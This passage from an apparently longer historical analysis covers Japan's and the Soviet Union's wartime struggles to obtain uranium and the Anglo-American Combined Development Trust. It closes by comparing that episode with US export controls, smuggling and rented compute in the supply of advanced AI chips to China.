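On 7 July 1943 army headquarters in Tokyo told Hiroshi Oshima, the ambassador in Berlin, to ask whether Germany could export uranium ore from Czechoslovakia. In September Oshima replied that he needed a statement of why it mattered. Nishina did not want the Germans to know that he was working on enrichment. His assistant Kunihiko Kigoshi suggested telling them that the uranium was a chemical catalyst, and in November Tokyo used this story, saying the catalyst was for making butanol.

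Tokyo now wanted 100 kg of uranium oxide, but Oshima pointed out that an earlier message had mentioned a ton, and he said he would order that much. The Germans did not believe that the uranium was for butanol production and refused. Kawashima then sent an angry message admitting that it was for atomic research, and Germany agreed late in 1943 to send it in two Japanese submarines.

The submarine Ro-501 left Kiel with the first consignment on 30 March 1944 and sank on the way. The fate of the other consignment is uncertain. Major Yasukazu Kigoshi, the assistant's brother, had supervised the loading of both but could not confirm whether it had arrived. In 1953 Yoichi Yamamoto, an army officer who had worked on uranium procurement, wrote that Japan received 500 kg of German oxide in 1944.

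Weapons and Warfare accepts that at least part of the ton arrived. It cites an American admiral's statement that his forces fought two Japanese submarines off Iceland in the summer of 1944 and that one escaped. But Ro-501 had left Kiel in March and should have been far from Iceland by then. A damaged submarine's escape into the Atlantic also does not show that it reached Japan. Yamamoto was in a position to know, but he was writing almost a decade later. Japan asked Germany for uranium again in December 1944.

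### The cargo of U-234

By February 1945 German officials had collected 560 kg of uranium oxide for U-234, a large submarine bound for Japan. The oxide was loaded in ten cases at Kiel. The Deutsches U-Boot-Museum's *Mysterious Cargo* dates the submarine's departure from Kiel to 25 March and its departure from Norway to 15 April. After Germany surrendered, the captain gave himself up to the American destroyer escort *Sutton* on 14 May. PBS's *U-234* notes that the two Japanese passengers had already killed themselves. The boat reached Portsmouth, New Hampshire, on 19 May.

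Uranium was a tiny part of the cargo. The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Long Blue Line* gives a total of 300 tons, including 74 tons of lead, 26 tons of mercury and 7 tons of optical glass.

If the oxide was pure U3O8, it contained about 475 kg of natural uranium, of which 3.4 kg was uranium-235. This was about 6 percent of the natural uranium used to make one Hiroshima-type bomb. Less than a ton of the best Congo ore would have supplied the same amount. By Nobuuji's estimate of 10 kg of uranium-235 per bomb, however, the cargo would have seemed to contain a third of what Japan needed for one bomb.

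| Source | Date | Uranium oxide | Outcome | Share of one Hiroshima-type bomb, if delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kikune mine, army orders | 1944 | 1,000 kg ordered | very small output | 10% |
| Ro-501 | March 1944 | part of one ton | sank | less than 10% |
| Second Japanese submarine | 1944 | perhaps 500 kg | disputed | 5% |
| Ishikawa | April to August 1945 | not known | war ended | not known |
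| U-234 | April 1945 | 560 kg | surrendered | 6% |

### The "U-235" label

The cases on U-234 reportedly had "U-235" written on them. This was more likely a mistake in the submarine's number than a sign that the uranium was enriched, as some people have thought. The Americans made the same mistake. According to ORAU's *U-234*, General Groves was at first told that the boat was called U-235, which almost gave him "apoplexy".

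The 475 kg would have been enough for seven Hiroshima-type bombs if it had been bomb-grade, but Germany had no plant that could have enriched so much uranium. Wolfgang Hirschfeld, the boat's radio chief, remembered men with Geiger counters finding strong radiation on the containers. This does not show that the uranium was enriched, because natural uranium also sets off a Geiger counter.

The cargo list confirms that the shipment included the oxide, but the museum knows of no public document that records what it was for or what the Americans did with it. Atomic research is the most likely purpose, because Kawashima had given that reason for the earlier order. Japanese industry also wanted uranium ore as a source of radium, but refined oxide contains almost no radium.

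An archivist at the US Energy Department thought it possible, but not probable, that some of the uranium oxide carried by the submarine U-234 ended up in the Hiroshima bomb. Oak Ridge shipped the last of that bomb's uranium in mid-July, less than two months after the submarine reached Portsmouth. The cargo was also only about one eight-thousandth of the uranium the American army had obtained by the end of July.

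Even witnesses to the unloading disagreed. Hirschfeld wrote that the uranium stayed on board until July. Commander Alexander Moffat, an American officer, remembered it coming ashore within about a week, in the saddle tanks on the outside of the boat. A navy memorandum of 28 May reported that the cargo containers were already ashore, which supports Moffat's date. But the officer who supervised the loading said he put the cargo in the boat's mine tubes, as Hirschfeld also remembered.

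### Interrogations, memoirs and the Kuroda papers

After the war, Japanese scientists had good reason to say little. *Nuclear Weapons History* (Shapley, 1978), an article in *Science*, reports that the Americans who interrogated Nishina concluded that there had been no bomb project. The American physicist Philip Morrison recalled of his own visit that "they didn't talk about it and we didn't ask about it much". But a Japanese rear admiral described the Kyoto research to the US Army in detail, so the interrogators could have learned more.

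The Americans based their conclusion that Japan had no large program on more than these interviews. Robert Furman, who took part in the American inspection, explained that his team was looking for something the size of Oak Ridge, which was much larger than a 40,000-square-foot warehouse. A complex of that size would have been much harder to hide than laboratory notes.

Arakatsu later claimed that he did the research to keep young scientists from being sent to fight. Masa Takeuchi, who built RIKEN's separator, wrote that he worked on it only under orders. Shapley doubts both explanations, because the scientists could have let the work lapse in 1940 and again in 1943 but kept it going. A lack of ore was also a convenient excuse for a technical failure. The shortage is better documented than the scientists' motives, because wartime messages between Tokyo and Berlin record attempts to relieve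 it.

The best-known Japanese documents are notes of meetings between Nishina and Nobuuji in 1943 and 1944. The chemist Kazuo Kuroda took them to the United States in 1949, and his widow returned them to RIKEN after his death. Physics Today's *Atomic plans return to Japan* reported that they contain diagrams of a weak atomic bomb. Rider and his colleagues translated the notes and found only drawings of a separator and of equipment for making uranium hexafluoride. They also report that Kuroda sometimes altered the notes in front of his students, so the notes need support from other evidence.

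The least credible claim is that Japan tested a bomb near Hungnam on 12 August 1945. It comes from a 1946 newspaper story based on the account of one unnamed Japanese officer. History News Network reports that the historian Walter Grunden questions it. The uranium supply also makes the claim doubtful, because the army and navy were still trying to obtain uranium half a ton at a time.

### Ore and the other limits

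The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History names priorities and uranium as Japan's main obstacles, and calls procurement the major obstacle to enrichment. Procurement would have been the major obstacle for an enrichment factory, but it does not explain why the laboratory work failed.

RIKEN tried to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion. The separator was an upright tube that held uranium hexafluoride gas between a hot core and a cooler outer wall. The lighter molecules, which contain uranium-235, should drift toward the core and rise while the heavier ones move toward the wall and sink, so uranium-235 should slowly collect at the top.

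Takeuchi took 18 months to build the apparatus, while American physicists, according to Shapley, could set up similar or larger experiments in a few weeks. A colleague with experience of thermal diffusion was not assigned to help him. By the spring of 1944 the group was short of hexafluoride, and the gas had corroded the copper tube. Early in 1945 the separator yielded a little material, but tests with RIKEN's cyclotron indicated that it was not uranium-235. An air raid burned down the building and the separator in April, or in March by some accounts. At about that time, the boys at Ishikawa were digging ore for the separator.

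A surviving sample may be further evidence of the failure. In 2026, researchers at Yamagata University, where Kunihiko Kigoshi had moved his work in 1945, analyzed powder from an old bottle. The university's *山形大学に残る木越邦彦関連試料RIU2を科学分析* (2026) reports that the label, dated 11 May 1945, seems to describe a uranium compound stuck to the wall of a separation tube. The powder contained 0.72 percent uranium-235, the same share as natural uranium. It was mainly uranium tetrafluoride and also contained copper, which a corroding copper tube would produce. This does not prove that the tube never separated anything, since a deposit on the wall need not match the gas at the top. The university also says only that the sample may be linked to Kigoshi's experiments.

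More ore would not have helped this device. According to the Los Angeles Times, Takeuchi's diary mentions a plan to process hundreds of tons of uranium at 300 milligrams a day. At that rate, one kilogram would take nine years, so the two figures are inconsistent. Even if 300 milligrams was the planned daily output of enriched uranium, producing the 64 kg in the Hiroshima bomb would have taken almost 600 years.

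In *Historical Sketch of the Scientific Field Survey in Hiroshima*, Shimizu (1982) recalled that Arakatsu had only two staff members and a few students in his Kyoto laboratory during the war. One professor on the project made pure uranium metal powder from oxide, so the group had at least some uranium to work with. The group finished a basic centrifuge design a few months before the surrender but never built the machine, which Shimizu blamed on the bombing of industry.

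Ore would have been a more immediate limit on a reactor, though nobody in Japan tried to build one. To become critical, the last German pile would have needed about 3.7 tons of heavy water and at least 3 tons of uranium metal, more than twice as much uranium as all three orders of 1944 would have supplied. American inspectors reported that the Kyoto project got 20 grams of heavy water a month from ammonia plants in Korea and Kyushu. At that rate, 3.7 tons would have taken more than 15,000 years. The large plant at Hungnam might have rivaled Vemork if Japan had equipped it to concentrate heavy water.

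Making that much heavy water by electrolysis would have taken about 600,000 megawatt-hours of electricity. Industrial-scale enrichment would also have needed a lot of power, but Japan never built a plant large enough for the electricity supply to become a problem.

The Kyoto group received 600,000 yen in 1943, part of which went toward a cyclotron. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History puts Arakatsu's initial funding at less than $80,000, about 1/25,000 of what the United States spent on its bombs. Poor ore prospects may have discouraged the army and navy from spending more, since Suzuki had warned about uranium in 1940. But the difficulty of the engineering probably discouraged the navy's committee more than Japan's lack of uranium did, because the committee thought that even Germany and the United States, which had far better access to ore, could not build a bomb during the war.

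## The Anglo-American attempt to control the world's uranium, and the Soviet response

Japan lacked uranium because of where the deposits lay. The United States and Britain deliberately tried to keep uranium from other countries, above all the Soviet Union. By the end of 1945 they controlled almost all the uranium being mined in the world, yet the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. Uranium shortages probably delayed the Soviet program by about a year, and the Anglo-American purchases caused only part of that delay.

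At first the American army wanted foreign ore partly to save its own. Groves (1945) explained in *Atomic Fission Bombs*, an April memorandum for Secretary of War Henry Stimson, that relying on American and Canadian ore could have nearly exhausted the continent's known deposits by the end of the war. But the postwar plans in the memorandum included bringing the world's available uranium and thorium under American and British control. Thorium mattered because a reactor can turn it into uranium-233, another possible bomb material.

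### The Murray Hill survey

In February 1943 the army decided to survey the world's uranium and thorium deposits, even though Congo ore was already arriving faster than the refineries could treat it. It hired Union Carbide, whose subsidiary already sold it Colorado uranium (Chenoweth, 1997, *Raw Materials Activities of the Manhattan Project on the Colorado Plateau*). Union Carbide set up the Union Mines Development Corporation, which worked at cost. From June 1943 an army office in New York, the Murray Hill Area, supervised the corporation, which posed as an international mining company interested in tungsten, molybdenum and vanadium.

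The work began in libraries, where researchers went through about 67,000 volumes, more than half in foreign languages, and wrote reports on every recorded occurrence of uranium ore. Geologists and mining engineers then examined sites in more than 20 foreign countries and 36 American states. Other staff improved portable Geiger counters so that field parties could estimate an ore's grade on the spot. A group in Denver studied how to concentrate Colorado ore and later tested nearly every other known type.

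Most of the fieldwork took place on the Colorado Plateau, where 48 geologists and engineers were working by February 1944. Even in secret reports, they could not use the word "uranium" and instead wrote "S-37" for uranium minerals and "SOQ" for the oxide.

The survey was better at identifying known deposits than at ruling out unknown ones. The prewar surplus had given prospectors little reason to look for more uranium, and a library search could not reveal deposits that no one had found. American field parties also had no access to the Soviet interior, which Soviet geologists had barely prospected for uranium.

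### The Combined Development Trust

In June 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill signed an agreement creating the Combined Development Trust, which was to buy and control uranium and thorium ores outside American and British territory. The Combined Policy Committee, which the Quebec Agreement had set up the year before, appointed the Trust's six members. Groves was chairman. The other Americans were George Harrison, a former head of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and the geologist Charles Leith. Sir Charles Hambro, a former director of the Bank of England, led the British side, with Frank Lee of the Treasury and George Bateman, a Canadian who had run mines.

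The American and British governments each contributed half of the Combined Development Trust's initial $25 million. Groves kept the American money in a special account outside the normal audit system. By the time he left the Trust in 1947, he had deposited $37.5 million in the account, more than the $27.6 million the army had spent on all its raw materials by the end of 1946. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Combined Development Trust* (2014) calls this his personal bank account and says its purpose was to avoid congressional oversight.

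Britain paid half, but on 4 July 1945 the Combined Policy Committee allocated everything the Trust received to the United States until the war ended. The State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* records the British members' complaint that this left their country with no reserve.

The Trust's dealings outside the Congo show most clearly that it wanted to keep ore from others. In Portugal it sought complete control of deposits that were large enough, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee*, for another country to carry out "extensive experimental work", though the United States already had far more ore than it needed for experiments. In Travancore, an Indian state whose sands contained thorium, British officials had secured full control of exports, and mining had stopped while they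 negotiated. Brazil signed an agreement on similar sands in July 1945.

### The agreement with Belgium

The most important supplier was Belgium, which governed the Congo. Its agreement dates from 26 September 1944, a few weeks after Allied troops entered Brussels, although the museum places it in 1945. Spaak (1944) enclosed the full text in *The Belgian Minister for Foreign Affairs (Spaak) to the American Ambassador...*. The text began with a declaration that all uranium and thorium ores, wherever they were, should be under "effective control for the protection of civilization".

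Belgium promised to deliver ore containing about 3,440,000 pounds (1,560 metric tons) of uranium oxide, about half the amount the army had received from the Congo by the end of July 1945. The promised oxide contained about 1,320 tons of uranium, enough to make plutonium for 55 Nagasaki-type bombs at the wartime rate of 24 tons per bomb. In return, the two governments would help Union Minière get the materials to reopen the Shinkolobwe mine.

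The agreement also gave the United States and Britain first refusal on all the Congo's uranium and thorium until the contract was complete and for ten years afterward. Belgium could keep reasonable amounts for research and industry, but it needed American and British consent to use the ore as a source of energy. If those two countries used Congo ore for commercial power, they had to let Belgium take part "on equitable terms", which the agreement did not define. All three governments kept the agreement secret.

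In December 1945 Groves told the Combined Policy Committee that the Trust wanted to extract high-grade ore as early as possible and hoped to exhaust the Congo deposits within ten years. On that schedule, the ten-year limit would have given Belgium a free hand again only at about the time the ore ran out.

Union Minière still had some bargaining power. When its subsidiary African Metals negotiated two further contracts in 1945, it insisted on a gold clause to protect the price against a fall in the currency. The British accepted the clause for their half of the cost. American law did not allow one, so the Americans paid a 15 percent premium on their half instead.

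### What the Trust controlled

On 3 December 1945, Groves (1945) summed up the results of the world survey in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman...*, a letter to the head of the Combined Policy Committee. He wrote that the Trust countries controlled "97% of the world's uranium output from presently producing countries". The museum reports this as 97 percent of the world's uranium ore, which is a much stronger claim. Groves gave separate, far lower figures for ore that nobody was yet mining.

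| Supply | Trust countries | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium output of countries already producing | 97% | 3% |
| Large deposits of lower grade, suitable for early commercial development | 60%, in South Africa | 40%, in Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits that might be developed in ten years or more, if cost did not matter | 35%, in the United States and India | 65%, in the Soviet Union and Argentina |
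| Thorium | about 65%, in India and Brazil | about 35% |

Groves called these figures rough approximations and wrote that complete control was impossible. He named the Soviet Union and possibly Sweden as the only countries that might challenge the Trust in the near future. But he considered Soviet ore far inferior and probably unavailable "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

When the Combined Policy Committee discussed the letter, Groves said there was no evidence of any high-grade deposits in the Soviet Union. According to the minutes, working the low-grade Soviet and Argentine deposits would require "a revolution in extraction technique". Groves then asked the committee, whose membership had changed, to restate its policy of seeking exclusive control of all deposits. Robert Patterson, Stimson's successor, saw no alternative to this policy until the powers could reach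 a wider arrangement with adequate assurances. The others agreed.

### The bombing of Oranienburg

The Americans had already used force to keep uranium from the Soviets. Most of Groves's other objectives in Germany lay in the path of the French army, but Auer's uranium works at Oranienburg were in the future Soviet zone. His intelligence mission had no chance of reaching them before Soviet troops did, so he asked General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, to have them bombed.

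Schüttmann and Schnatz compared Groves's account with the records of the US Eighth Air Force. The Eighth had planned a routine attack on oil targets around Leipzig for 15 March 1945. Then a top-priority request arrived from the headquarters of General Carl Spaatz, who commanded the American strategic bombers in Europe. Spaatz's staff chose the targets, the size of the force, the fuses and the direction of attack, which the Eighth normally chose itself. The orders named only a railway yard in Oranienburg, but the Auer works stood on both sides of the tracks, next to one of the two aiming points.

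The force of 612 aircraft was very large for a small railway yard. Its recorded bombs total about 1,504 short tons of high explosive and 178 short tons of incendiaries, almost exactly the amounts in Groves's memoir. If the crews followed their loading orders, more than three-quarters of the explosive bombs had fuses that delayed the explosion by one to twelve hours. Schüttmann and Schnatz think the planners wanted to obstruct repairs. They also ask whether the planners hoped to kill specialists whom the Soviet Union might otherwise recruit, but the records they cite contain no such instruction. Unexploded bombs forced the authorities to evacuate parts of the town about 50 times between 1969 and 1998.

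An equally heavy raid on the German army headquarters at Zossen helped hide the purpose of the attack on the Auer works. An Allied damage report described the works as a maker of gas masks, which was true, but omitted its uranium processing. Five weeks later Groves told Stimson that a plant for turning ore into metal had been destroyed, and cited this as evidence that Germany could no longer use an atomic bomb. He probably meant the Auer plant at Oranienburg. In his memoir he openly acknowledged that the works lay in the Soviet zone.

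Nikolaus Riehl, Auer's head of research, fell into Soviet hands and twice toured the ruins with Soviet specialists, who shook their heads and exchanged knowing looks. He did not understand why until much later, when he concluded that they already knew the raid had been aimed at them. The raid destroyed buildings and equipment, but Riehl and several colleagues knew how to replace them. The Soviet authorities took them to the Soviet Union, where they helped build a uranium works. Schüttmann and Schnatz conclude that the bombing hardly affected the Soviet project.

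### Soviet shortages during the war

Soviet physicists started with very little uranium or heavy water. They bought uranium compounds from photographic shops, which stocked small amounts for toning prints. When Igor Kurchatov took charge of the Soviet project in 1943, the country had only 2 to 3 kg of heavy water, and a reactor needed at least 3 tons.

Kurchatov chose graphite partly because heavy water was scarce. Soviet industry could make graphite in bulk, although making it pure enough took time. Using graphite avoided the heavy-water shortage that had defeated the German reactor builders, but it required more uranium. F-1, Kurchatov's first reactor, contained about 45 tons of uranium, while the American heavy-water reactor CP-3 had needed only 2.5 tons.

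In late 1942 the Soviet government ordered uranium mining at Taboshar, in what is now Tajikistan, but the mine at first produced only a few tons a year. Soviet buyers also ordered uranium compounds in the United States. American officials allowed small shipments in 1943, partly because a refusal would have shown that uranium was important. The shipments totaled less than a ton, far too little for a reactor, but postwar suspicion about them led to the House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Hearings Regarding Shipment of Atomic Material to the Soviet Union* (1950).

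A refusal would not have kept the secret. Groves told Stimson that Soviet diplomats and spies had shown a strong interest in the American project since early 1943. The museum says that the British diplomat Donald Maclean, who worked in Washington from 1944 and spied for Moscow, gave Stalin access to some information about the Trust's work.

### Captured uranium and new mines

In the spring of 1945 Soviet physicists searched Germany for uranium, as the Americans were doing. Yuli Khariton and Isaak Kikoin traced about 100 tons of uranium oxide, containing about 85 tons of uranium. Khariton later recalled Kurchatov telling him that this find had saved about a year. The Americans had removed the larger Stassfurt stock from the future Soviet zone weeks earlier.

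The captured oxide helped fuel F-1, which went critical in Moscow on 25 December 1946. A production reactor needed much more, so the Soviet Union expanded mining at home and in the countries it occupied or dominated. The table gives approximate production in tons of uranium, from figures published since the Cold War ended.

| Year | Soviet Union | Eastern Germany | Czechoslovakia | Poland and Bulgaria | Total |
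|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| 1946 | 50 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 110 |
| 1947 | 130 | 150 | 50 | 10 | 340 |
| 1948 | 180 | 320 | 100 | 30 | 630 |
| 1949 | 280 | 770 | 150 | 70 | 1,270 |

The largest source was in Saxony, in old silver-mining districts across the mountains from Joachimsthal. By 1949 eastern Germany had produced more than half of the uranium in the table. Groves did not mention Germany in his letter of December 1945, even in his list of regions where geologists might still find uranium. Czechoslovakia's output in 1948 was six to eight times what Joachimsthal had produced before the war.

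Soviet deposits were harder to use. According to the museum, the promising ones in Tajikistan and Kazakhstan were so isolated that building roads, power supplies and other infrastructure would take years. Central Asian miners dug ore that contained only a fraction of a percent uranium, and at first they carried some of it out of the mountains on donkeys.

The Soviet state kept costs down by forcing people to work. Prisoners and deportees mined uranium in Central Asia. In Czechoslovakia, the authorities used German prisoners of war and later political prisoners. In Saxony, officials conscripted many of the first miners, though others came for the higher pay and rations. The Saxon mines had more than 100,000 workers by about 1950. Drilling without water filled the tunnels with dust, and poor ventilation let radon build up. Thousands of the miners later developed lung cancer.

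### Forecasts of the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union started its first production reactor in the Urals in June 1948, with about 150 tons of uranium. It tested a plutonium bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and three weeks after the Hiroshima bombing.

Groves had expected this to take much longer, telling American officials in 1945 that the Soviet Union might need twenty years. His estimate was based at least partly on his view of Soviet ore. Leo Szilard recalled a conversation that May with James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who had heard from Groves that Russia had no uranium. By contrast, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, the scientists who oversaw the early American program, had warned in September 1944 that a technically capable country could catch up in three or four years.

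In 1948 Groves was still confident, but he gave a different reason. He wrote in a magazine article, which the museum quotes, that the Soviet Union lacked "enough precision industry, technical skill or scientific numerical strength" to match the Manhattan Project. He had therefore misjudged Soviet industry and expertise as well as ore. That July the Central Intelligence Agency estimated that the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before mid-1950 and would most likely have its first in mid-1953.

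The forecast based on ore rested on two faulty assumptions: that the known rich deposits were almost the whole useful supply, and that poor ore would stay in the ground because it was too expensive to mine. The second assumption makes sense for a company that has to sell its uranium, but not for a government that wants a bomb and can force people to dig. Groves had written that Soviet ore would be available if costs were disregarded, but he did not treat this as a likely choice, even though the United States had just spent nearly $2 billion on its own bombs.

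American experience should also have made him more cautious. During the war the army had recovered about a thousand tons of oxide from Colorado tailings that averaged less than half a percent. The work required mills and labor but no major new techniques.

The 97 percent figure was also a poor measure of the Trust's power to stop a rival, which needed only enough uranium for its first reactors. In his letter, Groves put the minimum working stock for an atomic project at 100 tons of uranium and thorium. F-1 and the first Soviet production reactor together held about 195 tons of uranium, or 5 percent of the 4,000 tons that the American army had obtained by the end of July 1945. The Trust could have controlled all but a few percent of the world's supply and still have left enough for a Soviet bomb.

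### How much time denial cost

A policy of denial can be worthwhile even if it only delays a rival, and a lack of uranium did delay the Soviet Union. Schüttmann and Schnatz write that the captured stocks, the German experts and the Saxon and Thuringian mines let the Soviets finish their first bomb a year earlier than planned. That is hard to reconcile with a Soviet government order of June 1946, which called for a bomb to be ready for testing by the beginning of 1948. But it is plausible that the bomb would have taken a year longer without the German uranium, which agrees with Kurchatov's estimate.

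Judging from the production figures, uranium supply appears to have held up the first reactor more than the second. By the end of 1945, Soviet mines had produced only about a third of the uranium that F-1 would need. Without the captured oxide, Kurchatov would have had to wait for ore mined in 1946 to pass through untried refineries. By the end of 1947, the mines had produced about 465 tons in total, enough for both reactors even if the refineries had lost half of it. The production reactor did not start until June 1948, so by then construction was probably delaying the program more than ore supply.

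A comparison with the United States gives a rough limit on the total delay. The American project took about three years from the decision to build factories, in June 1942, to its first test. The Soviet project took four years from Stalin's decision to give it top priority in August 1945. Damage from the German invasion and weaker Soviet industry contributed to the extra year, as did the shortage of uranium. But Soviet spies had supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, which should have made the work faster than the American project's. With plenty of uranium from the start, the Soviet Union might therefore have tested a bomb between a few months and two years earlier, most likely about one year.

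Anglo-American policy caused only some of that delay. The Soviet Union would have entered 1945 with few working mines even if the Trust had never existed, and the wartime Congo ore was already going to the United States under earlier contracts. Removing the Stassfurt stock probably delayed the Soviet program more than any of the Trust's purchases did, because the stock held enough uranium for both Soviet reactors and the Soviet Union would have acquired it within months. The Trust's contracts kept Congo ore off the market after the war, but by 1947 the Soviet Union was getting enough uranium from mines that the Trust could not reach.

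## Advanced computer chips as a chokepoint in artificial intelligence

The Combined Development Trust controlled nearly all the uranium being mined in 1945, but the Soviet Union still found enough for its first reactors. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted a rival's access to a different input, the advanced chips that developers in China use to train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems.

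By late 2026 the United States had roughly 16 times as much compute, or processing capacity, as China, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. The best Chinese models were nonetheless only about six and a half months behind the American ones. One reason is that Chinese companies got nearly half their compute from chips they smuggled in or rented abroad. Another is that the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling, whereas the uranium needed for a bomb stayed within a narrow range.

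### From the lithography machine to the data center

A chip factory prints circuits on silicon wafers by lithography, which projects a pattern of light onto a light-sensitive coating. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers, which they produce by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin. Only the Dutch company ASML sells these machines. BOFIT (2026), a research institute of the Bank of Finland, notes that ASML has restricted exports of its high-end machines to China. Chinese factories have to use older machines with 193-nanometer light and print the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

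Fabricating a chip takes months of printing, etching and adding material, layer by layer. The Taiwanese company TSMC does this for Nvidia, the American company that designs the leading AI chips, and for most of Nvidia's rivals. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips mounted beside it. Without this memory, the processor would spend much of its time waiting for data. An operator then links thousands of finished chips in a data center and supplies them with power.

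| Link | Main suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | no access to the best machines |
| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | SMIC, using older machines |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | severe shortage, domestic production starting |
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD and Google (US) | Huawei and smaller companies |
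| Data centers and power | many operators, mostly American | ample electricity, few advanced chips |

Half of the suppliers named in the table are foreign. The United States can still restrict their sales because its rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American inputs and technology (Kondi 2026, *Covert Compute*). The Trust had to buy the ore it wanted to deny to others, whereas the American government mostly relies on the law and on cooperation from its allies.

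### Who compares chips with uranium

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry, Heim and colleagues gave four reasons why chips might be easier to control than data or algorithms. Large training projects need so many chips and so much power that they are hard to hide. Chips are physical goods, so governments can withhold them. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Very few companies make them. The paper also warned that better algorithms and hardware would let developers do more with fewer chips, which would weaken any fixed limit on compute.

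In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) base a national strategy on the nuclear comparison. They want governments to restrict high-end AI chips much as they restrict fissile material, by tracking the chips, inspecting the sites that hold them and building security features into the hardware. These controls are aimed mainly at terrorists and rogue states. Between great powers they expect something more like the attacks on Vemork, with each state ready to sabotage a rival's most threatening AI project by cyberattack or, in the extreme case, by striking its data centers.

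In *AI as Normal Technology*, Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject nonproliferation as a model for governing AI. They argue that the knowledge needed to build capable systems is already widespread and that falling costs keep making such systems easier to build, so keeping AI from spreading would require unprecedented international coordination.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, and his allies in Silicon Valley object that restrictions hand the Chinese market to Huawei and other rivals, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación* (2026). If they are right, chips resemble Chilean nitrate more than uranium, because the threat of being cut off drives investment in a substitute. Nvidia has an obvious interest in this argument. Anthropic, an American AI developer that competes with Chinese ones, has an interest in the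 opposite case and calls the controls "incredibly successful". It says China is close behind because of talent, loopholes and the copying of American models.

### American rules and the sale of the H200

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the chip rules. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* traces the rules' frequent changes. BIS issued the first broad restrictions in October 2022. Nvidia then designed chips that fell just below the performance limits, and BIS tightened the limits a year after the first restrictions. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced a worldwide license requirement, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration declined to enforce it.

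In December 2025 President Trump went further and allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was then one generation behind Nvidia's best chips, and by late 2026 it was two behind. A rule that followed in January 2026 limited exports to China to half the quantity sold to American customers for use in the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). An independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff on them as they passed through the United States.

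Far fewer chips reached China than these licenses allowed. According to Reuters, the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. In November, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimated that only about 40,000 H200s had entered mainland China, less than one for every twenty chips approved.

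Beijing was responsible for much of the difference. It restricted imports of the H200 to encourage Chinese companies to use domestic processors, and Financial Express reports that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. At about $34,000 a chip, the average value of one large Singaporean customer's Nvidia imports, that would pay for about 70,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost about $20 billion. If there really were 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, most of them must have been sold in other quarters or not yet sold.

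On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. She did not explain why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

### Smuggled chips

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that favors strict controls, estimated in October 2026 that smuggled chips supplied about 22 percent of China's AI compute. Nobody can observe this share directly, but court cases show how the smuggling works. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* describes how an American export officer visited a warehouse in Southeast Asia in December 2025 to check on a company's Nvidia servers. According to the indictment, the officer saw dummy servers fitted with stickers peeled from the real ones, which had gone to China. The company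 had bought at least $510 million worth of the servers.

The largest known case of suspected chip smuggling involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. According to Grunewald, Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had located "substantially" all of them in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. In another case, American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro and two other people with diverting about $2.5 billion of technology to China.

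It has never been legal to sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports on research that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese models, suggesting that developers trained them on Blackwell hardware. These patterns cannot show whether a company smuggled the chips or rented them.

Enforcement was limited for a long time. In 2025 the United States had eight export-control officers abroad, only one of them in Southeast Asia. Mint reports that the total was due to reach 20 by the end of 2026. Nvidia announced in November that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use software that verifies each chip's location. It had opposed a bill that would make such checks compulsory.

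### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

A Chinese company can use chips it doesn't own by renting time on them in a foreign data center, sending its data and code there, and downloading the finished model. BIS had earlier advised that export rules did not cover computing capacity provided as a service (WilmerHale, *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Data centers then multiplied in Malaysia and its neighbors. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand all became top-ten importers of AI chips (National Law Review, *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, 2026).

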